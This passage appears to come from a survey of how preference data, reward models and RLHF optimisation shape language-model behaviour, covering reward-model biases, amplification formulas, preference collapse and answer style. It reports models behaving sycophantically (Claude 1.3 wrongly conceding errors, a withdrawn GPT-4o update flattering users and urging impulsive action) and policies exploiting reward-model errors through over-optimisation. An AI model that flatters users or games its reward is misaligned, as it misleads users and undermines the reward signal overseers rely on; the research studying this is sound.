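Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for hidden context in HH-RLHF, whose raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each kind of label and a third on both. Then they tested all three on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, written to trick a model into breaking its rules. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time, the harmlessness model 4% and the combined model 25%.

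In the original data, most harmful requests were in the harmlessness half, so a reward model could use the request to predict which standard applied. The researchers had to create part of the conflict themselves by having GPT-3.5 relabel half the data according to the opposite standard. The experiment shows what mixed instructions can do, but it is weaker evidence about models trained on the original labels. Almost any kind of averaging would also produce a result between the two extremes, so the better support for the Borda count comes from a simulation with known values, where the learned scores closely matched it.

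One partial remedy is to train reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters, though it doesn't show who disagreed. In one version, judging answers by the bottom of the range cut the rate of preferring harmful answers from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

### Comparing a reward model with its training data

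*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined what one set of preference pairs, HH-RLHF, had taught a real reward model. It used two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. OpenAssistant trained the earlier model on web answers, summaries and synthetic instructions, and the later one on the same data plus HH-RLHF. Both models scored the answers in HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs.

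GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features. Two were the dataset's goals, helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers called the other 17 "spoiler features", such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model might learn to reward by accident. They then fitted a regression:

reward = α + Σ β_f · x_f + error

Here α is a constant for each pair, x_f is 1 if the text has feature f and 0 otherwise, and β_f is the "feature imprint". An imprint is close to a reward gap, the difference in average reward between answers with and without a feature, but the regression also holds the other features constant.

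Harmlessness had an imprint of −0.85 in the earlier model and 2.09 in the later one, on scales about 14 points wide. Training on HH-RLHF had evidently led the later model to reward harmlessness. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Without the earlier model for comparison, someone might have mistakenly attributed the later model's preference for eloquence to HH-RLHF's raters.

"Alignment resistance" is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the rater rejected. It fell from 43% in the earlier model to 26% in the later one. Both models scored the rejected answer higher on 18% of pairs, and only the later model did so on another 8%.

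Some of that resistance may reflect doubtful labels. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of pairs. When it did find one, it agreed with the rater on 86% of the pairs where both reward models also agreed with the rater, but on only 34% of those where both disagreed. The raters in the second group may have chosen carelessly, or similar pretraining text may have given the language models a shared idea of helpfulness that the raters didn't hold. Revel and colleagues consider both possible, but had no access to the pretraining data to check. Raters also often disagree with each other, so a reward model can't be expected to match every choice.

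The researchers also had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs, changing the tone but keeping the meaning. The later model's agreement with raters fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in positivity had a clear effect. When a rejected answer became more positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong order rose by 12%. This effect is small, but it is better evidence of cause than the regression because it comes from altering the text. Both results depend on GPT-4 Turbo's feature labels, some of which changed when other models did the labelling.

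### Values inherited from the base model

If the reward for eloquence didn't come from HH-RLHF's raters, it could have come from the earlier datasets or from the language model that the reward model was built on. Two studies of one-word answers provide evidence for the second possibility.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Tokens are the words and fragments that a language model reads and writes, and these vocabularies held roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them. Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored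 "freedom" highest.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this pattern was general. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They classified the answers using a dictionary from psychology that lists words for agency (individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "family").

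For the "best" questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the "worst" questions. Even the Llama-based models still had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models. This comparison couldn't separate the effect of the base model from that of size, because three of the four Gemma-based reward models were much larger than any of the Llama-based ones.

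#### Tracing the difference

The researchers next measured the probability that the language models themselves, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assigned to each agency or communion noun as an answer. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same split. Instruction tuning can use raters' choices, but the split also appeared in the versions that had only been pretrained.

A second test ran the logic of RLHF backwards. Training on a reward raises the probability of high-scoring answers, so a difference in probability between two models can be read as the reward that would turn one into the other. If p is Gemma's probability for a word and q is Llama's, the researchers' measure is

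½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

The first factor keeps words that neither model would ever produce from dominating the results. The top word was "Freedom", and the bottom one, apart from a formatting mark, was "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

#### How much preference data it takes

The best evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped shrinking. In separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to offset it.

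That amount was not enough to close the gap between the other two reward models and a third, built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Qwen-based model leaned even further towards communion than the Gemma-based one. Another team's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed markedly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. However, that team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and may preserve its leanings too.

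Because the preference data were identical, raters can't have caused the difference between the reward models. The practical effect of that difference is less certain, because the team tested small models on one-word answers and did not train a chatbot with the resulting scores. A reward model's bias towards "freedom" might have no visible effect on a chatbot's answer about burglary.

### How the prompt's framing affects the scores

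In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues also compared the scores with dictionaries that rate how positive or negative words are. With a prompt for the "best thing ever", nine of the ten reward models were more sensitive to differences among positive words than among negative ones. With a prompt for the "worst thing ever", the models were on average more sensitive to differences among negative words, though only five of the ten showed this individually. Non-committal answers such as "depends" scored well on both prompts, so the two sets of scores weren't exact opposites.

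These changes affect the user's prompt, not how the raters' task is framed, but Christian and colleagues suspect a connection. Raters usually choose which answer is better and seldom which is worse, so reward models may be good at separating fine answers from excellent ones but poor at separating bad answers from dangerous ones. The study did not test this, which would require training one reward model on "which is better?" and another on "which is worse?"

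Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for positivity, the effect remained clear in eight of ten models for the "worst" question but only two for the "best" question. They think the effect may come from the base model, which learned to expect common words in pretraining.

The team then compared the reward models with visitors to EloEverything, a website that shows people two things, people or concepts and asks which they rank higher. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the models' rankings correlated with the visitors' at 0.29 on average and with each other's at 0.55. The visitors ranked the item "Black people" around 200th of more than 7,000, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The visitors aren't a representative sample and saw pictures that the models weren't given, but those differences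 seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training is responsible, because the offensive answers that raters reject often mention minority groups. If so, raters who rejected racist answers may have trained the reward models to give lower scores to the names of the groups mentioned in them.

### Attributing a habit to raters

Suppose a reward model scores bulleted lists above paragraphs. A developer could first check the preference pairs to see whether raters chose lists more often. If they did, the developer could train reward models from several base models on the same pairs. If only one of these reward models scored lists higher, that would suggest the preference came from its base model. If all of them did, the raters would be a more likely source, though the base models might also have learned the preference from similar pretraining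 text. To find out which, the developer could reverse the labels on pairs that differ mainly in format, retrain, and see whether the preference reverses too.

Even when a preference comes from the pairs, most raters may not share it. In the burglary example, the paragraph scored highest although 60% of raters preferred the list. A developer who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that most raters favoured caution. Counting raters' choices between the two answers would correct the mistake, provided that raters had compared them directly.

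## How optimisation enlarges a small preference

If raters choose lists over paragraphs 60% of the time, an accurate reward model scores lists only 0.405 higher than paragraphs. A language model trained on those scores may still write lists almost every time, because optimisation can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in probability.

### From reward to probability

The training objective is the average reward minus a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from the base model. The formulas below use β = 1/λ, which measures optimisation pressure: the weaker the penalty, the larger β. (This is the inverse of the β in most papers.) Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the policy that maximises this objective exactly:

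π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective. For any policy π, the objective becomes

(1/β) · log Z(x) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical. So no other policy can do better than π*.

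Z cancels when we compare two answers. The trained model's odds of giving a list rather than a paragraph are the base model's odds multiplied by exp(β × reward gap). With a 60–40 preference, the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.405, so the multiplier is 1.5 to the power β. Suppose that 30% of the base model's answers to the burglary question are lists, the rest are paragraphs, and every list scores 0.405 higher than every paragraph.

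| Optimisation pressure (β) | Multiplier on the odds of a list | Share of lists after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 76% |
| 10 | 58 | 96% |
| 50 | about 640 million | over 99.9999% |

InstructGPT's penalty of 0.02 corresponds to a β of 50. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts typical penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, or a β of 10 to 100. The multiplier depends on β times the gap between reward scores, so the effect at a given β is weaker if the reward model's scores are closer together than the Bradley–Terry formula implies.

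### When a behaviour becomes more common

Real lists don't all get the same score, so Shapira and colleagues derive a more general result. Let g be 1 if an answer has some feature and 0 if it lacks it. The change in how often the feature appears is

Cov_base(g, exp(β · r)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the base model's answers, is positive if answers with the feature tend to have larger weights exp(β · r). For a yes-or-no feature it can be written as

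p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the feature's share of the base model's answers, m₁ is the average weight of answers that have it, and m₀ is the average weight of the others. In the burglary example at β = 1, p is 0.3, m₁ is 1.5, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.15. The change is 0.21 × 0.5 / 1.15, or 9 percentage points, which matches the rise from 30% to 39%.

At low pressure, exp(β · r) is close to 1 + β · r, so the change is roughly β · p · (1 − p) times the gap between the two groups' average scores. For the burglary lists, this approximation gives 8.5 points, slightly below the exact answer.

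The factor p · (1 − p) is zero if the base model always or never shows the feature. Optimisation shifts probability among answers the base model can already give, so it can't change the frequency of a behaviour that never varies. A base model that always corrects a certain false belief will go on correcting it, whichever answers the reward model scores higher. Optimisation can make a rare behaviour much more common, though. If only 1% of the base model's answers were lists, the share would still reach 37% at β = 10.

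At high pressure, a few answers with very high scores can matter more than the averages, so adding pressure can reverse the direction of a change as well as enlarge it. Suppose half of a base model's answers agree with a user's mistaken belief, and all of these score 1. The other half correct the user, and 95% of these score 0 while 5% score 3. Agreement has the higher average score, and at β = 1 its share of answers rises from 50% to 58%. At β = 2 its share falls to 26%, because the few high-scoring corrections now outweigh all the other answers combined.

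### Best-of-N selection

A developer can also use a reward model without retraining the language model. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to a prompt and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Here N sets the optimisation pressure. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in a feature's frequency is

N · Cov_base(g, U^(N−1))

where U is an answer's reward quantile, the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than it does.

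U depends only on the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. If every burglary list scored above every paragraph, even by a thousandth of a point, the user would see a paragraph only when all N answers were paragraphs. With lists making up 30% of the base model's answers, the share of lists shown would be 1 − 0.7^N, which is 76% for four answers and 97% for ten. In practice the scores of lists and paragraphs overlap, so a narrow average lead has much less effect.

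### Why the number of wins is not enough

Shapira and colleagues apply these results to sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's stated or implied belief even when it is wrong. One might expect agreement to earn more reward whenever agreeing answers win most of their comparisons with corrections. That is not always true. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap equals the average of

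log( P / (1 − P) )

over all pairs of an agreeing answer and a correction, where P is the proportion of raters who choose the agreeing answer. This quantity, the log-odds, grows without limit as P approaches 0 or 1, so one heavy defeat can outweigh many narrow wins.

Suppose a user wrongly believes that burglary has doubled. One possible answer agrees, and ten equally likely answers correct the mistake. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections 60% of the time, but to the tenth, which is especially clear, only 1% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54% of the time on average. But its log-odds of winning are 0.405 against each of the nine and −4.595 against the tenth, an average of −0.095, so the corrections have the higher average reward. At β = 1, a base model that agreed half the time would agree only 9% of the time after training and give the clear correction 86% of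 the time.

This is compatible with the Borda count. Total wins determine the order of individual answers, and the agreeing answer ranks second of the eleven, above the nine weaker corrections. But which group has the higher average also depends on how far apart the scores are, which the log-odds determine.

Real choices rarely fit the formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that a positive average still guarantees a positive reward gap if the average is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. For example, if every proportion lies between 10% and 90%, an average error of two percentage points could cancel log-odds of 0.22, which is more than half the lead in the burglary example.

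### Testing the prediction on agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which the user adds a wrong guess or an objection. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says, "I think the answer is Yes". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

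Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Corrective answers scored higher on most prompts, so optimisation should make a model less sycophantic on those prompts.

The researchers next let a different language model answer the prompts freely and applied best-of-N selection. As N grew, sycophancy rose where agreement had scored higher and fell where correction had scored higher. Part of this result was almost inevitable, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. But the test also showed that a gap measured on one model's scripted answers predicted the change in another model's unscripted ones. The second model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it, but that is a single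 pair of models.

The scripted answers that support the user may also sound warmer or more confident than the other set, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some of the apparent reward for agreement could therefore be a reward for tone.

The theorems assume an ideal case, with unlimited preference data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum separately for every prompt. In practice, developers train on limited data and may stop well before the optimum, and what a model learns on one prompt affects its answers to others. The theorems therefore show which way optimisation shifts a model's behaviour and how, but they can't be used to predict how often a particular chatbot will agree with its users. They also suggest a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward.

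### The loss of minority answers

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and training maximises reward with no penalty, the model gives that answer every time. At the usual strengths, the penalty softens this only slightly. Slocum and colleagues calculate that, at a β of 10, an 80–20 preference becomes a split of 99.9999% to 0.0001% in the model's answers if the base model gives both answers equally often.

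Xiao and colleagues stress that the problem remains even if the reward model represents raters perfectly. Any distortion in the reward model makes it worse. In the earlier Borda count example, the cautious paragraph scored about 0.14 higher than the list, although 60% of raters preferred the list. At a β of 50, that gap multiplies the paragraph's odds by about 1,100. A base model that wrote both equally often would end up writing the paragraph 99.9% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a 2026 review, describes this as optimisation sharpening the choices already built into the learned reward.

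#### A test with divided raters

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested the effect by training Llama 3.1 to favour one side of everyday dilemmas, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. The dilemmas covered six cultural values, and the researchers trained separate models towards each side of each value. To simulate disagreement, they reversed the preference labels on 25% or 45% of the training questions. They then counted how often the model favoured the majority's side on new questions. Before training, the figure is 50% because they averaged over both directions of training.

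| Split of the labels | Majority side favoured at β = 5 | Majority side favoured at β = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | 52% | 92% |
| 75 to 25 | 58% | 93% |
| 55 to 45 | 47% | 70% |

At high pressure, it made no difference if a quarter of the labels went against the majority. The 55–45 split had a weaker effect than the ideal formula predicts because the reward models often failed to identify the majority's side. Each had only about 220 to 250 preference pairs to learn from, and the labels were almost evenly divided. Their typical reward gap was 0.01 or less, compared with 0.2 for a perfect fit. Small gaps also make the β of 1,000 less extreme than it looks.

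The percentages come from the probabilities of two answer letters. At the highest pressure, the models trained on unanimous labels gave those letters only 41% of their total probability on average, but their free-text answers moved in the same direction as the percentages. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is fully on the trained side, the average free-text score rose from 4.4 at β = 5 to 6.2 at β = 1,000.

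One-sided training can also make the other view harder to obtain on request. In a separate experiment, Dierking and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train models on one side's answers. The share of multiple-choice questions on which the Llama model could take either side when instructed fell from 88% to 0.9%. The loss was much smaller when the model answered in its own words, as it usually still leaned towards the side it was told to take. Brief training on which answer matches which view raised the multiple-choice figure to 95%, while the model kept its trained default on 90% of questions.

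#### How much narrowing comes from preferences

A narrow range of answers does not by itself show that optimisation amplified raters' choices. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt varied in meaning at successive training stages of Olmo 3, a family of open models. The figures are percentages of the pretrained model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

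| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Most of the loss of variety came before any preference training. The Think version learned from the written reasoning of just two other models, which probably explains its large early drop. That drop left DPO little variety to remove. The reinforcement learning stage rewarded automatically checked answers, so this study provides little evidence about reinforcement learning on raters' choices. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's variety towards a target level, depending on the model and data.

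#### Keeping the proportions

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over answers. With the right bonus, the ideal policy gives answers in the proportions that the reward model predicts, so a 60–40 preference stays 60–40. On two small models, this reduced a measure of mismatch with those proportions by 29% and 41% compared with standard RLHF. Slocum and colleagues keep the penalty but split it into two parts, one that preserves variety and one that keeps the policy near the base model, which developers can adjust separately. Their best results came from a setting between the standard one and full proportionality, because too much variety reduced the quality of the answers.

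It is not always desirable for a model to give answers in proportion to how many raters prefer them. If 60% of raters pick the correct burglary figure and 40% pick a wrong one by mistake, the model should give the correct figure every time. Slocum and colleagues point out that amplification then works like a majority vote and removes noise. A developer therefore has to decide which disagreements to preserve.

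### When higher scores stop meaning better answers

Unlike amplification, which occurs even with a perfect reward model, over-optimisation arises from the reward model's errors. As training pushes the score higher, the quality it is supposed to measure levels off or falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A base model gives two common answers 49% of the time each and a rare one 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The reward model ranks the common answers correctly but gives the rare one the highest score because of an irrelevant feature. The reward model looks sound on ordinary samples because the rare answer rarely appears in them, but strong optimisation moves the policy towards this worst answer.

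*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that biasing less than 1% of the training data towards a format was enough to give a reward model a strong bias towards it. Best-of-N selection and a form of DPO that gathers new pairs during training both exploited such biases, because changing an answer's format is usually an easier way to raise its score than improving its content.

In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured over-optimisation using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained other reward models on its choices, optimised a policy against those models, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose with the square root of the policy's divergence from the base model, then stalled or declined.

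Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much more pressure additional preference data can support. For a simplified model of the problem, they prove that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence from the base model. Once K exceeds about log M, further divergence brings no reliable benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Doubling the useful divergence therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

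The experiments on data size used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models trained on M of its choices, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The measure for each reward model was the highest gold score that best-of-N selection reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, log M for 99.0%, the square root of M for 80% and M itself for 57%. The evidence for very slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. If the improvement were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, 500 times as much data would have raised it by about 40%. The experiments used no human raters and did not train a policy.

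Collecting new feedback as the model changes can also limit the damage. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation recurs in RLHF, DPO and selection among finished answers, and that repeatedly retraining the reward model slows it, though each round helps less than the last. New feedback can correct the reward model's mistakes, but if it comes from people with the same 60–40 taste for lists, optimisation will still enlarge that taste.

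## Answer style: length, lists, confidence, agreement and vocabulary

Few stylistic habits have good evidence at every stage, from raters' choices to the reward model's scores to the trained model's answers. For some habits, reward models even tend to give higher scores to the style that people like less.

### People and reward models compared on the same answers

In ordinary preference pairs, longer answers tend to contain more lists and detail. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated these features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by altering them one at a time. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add padding, lists, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

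For each feature, they had three people judge each of 100 such pairs and took the majority view. All four reward models they tested had been trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs.

| Feature added | How often people chose the altered answer | How often reward models scored it higher |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | About as often as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Padding | 33.7% | 60.1% |
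| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the reward models | About 61% |
| Agreement with the user | About 50% | Slightly less often than people |

On average, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. This overstates the models' errors, because many of the majorities were narrow. The published agreement rates imply that all three people agreed on only about one padded pair in six. The wide gaps in the table for padding and jargon are better evidence, since individual disagreements tend to average out.

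The researchers also measured how each feature correlated with the choices. The average correlation across the five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models, so people slightly disfavored the features that the reward models tended to reward.

Reward models may have learned from their training data to reward jargon itself. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer used jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4% of the time. Experts use technical terms, so the jargon may have accompanied better answers. But when people saw jargon added to an otherwise similar answer, most of them rejected it.

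Part of the gap may instead come from differences between the judges, who were online workers in the United States and Britain, and the raters who made the choices in Skywork. For vagueness, the researchers did the judging themselves because the questions were about language-processing research.

### Length

Raters tend to choose longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a positive correlation between length and choice in HH-RLHF, and a study in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data. But longer answers are often more complete, and when the extra words were only padding, people chose the longer version a third of the time. The claim that raters want length for its own sake is therefore the weakest part of the usual explanation.

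Some reward models favor long answers, while some newer ones are biased against them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 180 words and a correct answer in two versions, of about 170 and 480 words. The oldest model, from OpenAssistant, did no better than chance with the short correct answer but usually scored the long one above the wrong answer, so it was rewarding length. Several newer models were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected.

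This seems to conflict with the 60.1% for padded answers, but the two studies used different reward models, and padding may harm a calculation more than it harms general advice. One of the overcorrected models still tended to score longer answers higher on a broader benchmark, with a correlation of 0.27.

### Lists and other formatting

Reward models match human preferences most closely on lists. In the Skywork sample, when only one answer was a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. In the controlled test, the reward models differed from the human majority on only about one pair in eight.

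Very little biased data is enough to teach a reward model to favour a format, as *From Lists to Emojis* found. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes adding false labels to a set of 71,600 preference pairs. In 0.7% of the training pairs, the label favoured an answer in bold over the same answer in plain text, and in another 1.4% it favoured a list. A standard reward model trained on this data scored bold answers higher 89.0% of the time and lists higher 92.5% of the time. A few hundred pairs can have this effect because the answers in each pair differ only in formatting, so nothing else can explain the label.

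For lists, the last step, in which the reward leads the model to write more of them, has the least evidence. The policies in *From Lists to Emojis* exploited a planted reward for formatting, but a commercial chatbot may have learned to write lists from its demonstration answers rather than from a reward.

### Overused words

Language models are known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of this overuse by comparing two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one only pretrained and the other also tuned on instructions and preferences. Both versions continued 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the pretrained version's text and 51.4 times in the tuned version's. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to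 124.9. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the pretrained one, and it used all but one of them more often than the human authors had.

The comparison covers everything Meta did after pretraining, so it does not isolate preference training, though Juzek and Ward argue that none of the other steps is known to cause word overuse. They also tested whether people like the overused words. Llama wrote hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts. The researchers removed any version containing "delve" or another of the 21 most notorious words, because readers had begun to react against them. From the rest, they chose 30 pairs of similar length, with many of the overused words in one version and few in the other.

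The participants came from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often recruit raters there. Across 4,039 ratings, they chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward call this highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. Their regression, which allows for differences between participants and between texts, implies a margin of error of about three percentage points, so an even split is still possible.

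"Nuanced" had the largest increase of any word, yet people chose the word-heavy version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Participants may have noticed the word and disliked it.

A very slight preference could still be enough to shift a model's vocabulary. If a reward model learned a 52.4–47.6 split exactly, optimisation at a β of 50 would multiply the odds of the favoured version by about 120. But Juzek and Ward did not test a reward model, so their study lacks evidence for this step. All five of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, though some reached 0.4. A word could therefore also gain reward because it is typical of a certain model, even if no rater likes it.

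If raters do prefer these words, the reason is unknown. Some commentators have suggested that the words are common in the raters' own varieties of English, but earlier work by Juzek and Ward did not confirm this. Raters who skim unfamiliar text may also take certain words as a sign of quality.

### Confidence

Raters seem to dislike doubt more than they like certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted expressions of both in four preference datasets, one of them synthetic. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). The gap was larger for phrases such as "I'm not sure" (5.02% in rejected answers and 4.47% in chosen ones). In direct comparisons, hedged answers lost to both plain and emphatic ones.

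OpenAssistant's reward model, trained on the same datasets, showed much larger differences. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Zhou and colleagues gave it only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's", so the gaps might differ for complete answers.

Reward models also favored confident wording in tests with complete answers. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the accuracy of their five reward models fell by 22.6% on average. All five also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated without a hedge. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached different confidence ratings to otherwise identical answers. The reward models consistently scored the version with the higher rating above the other, even for answers marked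 as worse in the benchmark.

Models also tend to express more confidence after preference training. Zhou and colleagues found that the GPT-3 and Llama 2 models they tested expressed doubt more often than certainty before RLHF, and the reverse was true afterwards. When Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their own confidence from 0 to 10, the ratings were spread out before preference training and clustered near the top afterwards.

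Leng and colleagues also found causal evidence by retraining a reward model to favour high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. PPO training against the corrected reward model reduced the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On one mathematics benchmark, the gap was 6.4 percentage points smaller than after ordinary PPO, with no loss of accuracy.

The evidence about raters is weaker. The differences in the datasets are small, and a rater who rejects a hedged answer may be reacting to a mistake in it rather than to the hedging. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models to express their certainty, 53% of the emphatic answers were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. Raters' instructions also matter. InstructGPT's raters were told to reward humility, and that model may have learned to hedge too much.

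Overconfidence also has a cause that doesn't involve raters. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) points out that rewarding only correct answers during training encourages guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Developers use such rewards to train reasoning models, which may explain part of those models' overconfidence.

People can trust a model too much even when it doesn't claim certainty. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people in the United States decided whether to rely on an AI's answers to hard trivia questions. They relied on plain, unhedged answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

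### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues argued early on, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), that raters contribute to sycophancy. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user asked "Are you sure?" about an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

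The researchers then had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF for 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But the effect was small, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

Anthropic trained the reward model for Claude 2 on both human and AI judgments. In a test on 266 common misconceptions, the model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually beat the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it lost 45% of the time. The agreeing answers were the best of 4,096 attempts, so the test shows how the reward model scores unusually persuasive flattery.

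Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N selection made answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong belief or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often and adjusted its feedback more to what users liked. It was already sycophantic before this stage, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed.

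#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that an honest correction scores one point above flattery on the main signal but two points below it on users' clicks. If clicks have 20% of the weight and the main signal has the rest, the correction leads by 0.4 points overall, but if clicks have 40%, flattery leads by 0.2.

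Clicks also differ from hired raters' choices because the person clicking is the one being flattered. In the misconception test by Sharma and colleagues, the crowd workers judged answers to someone else's mistake.

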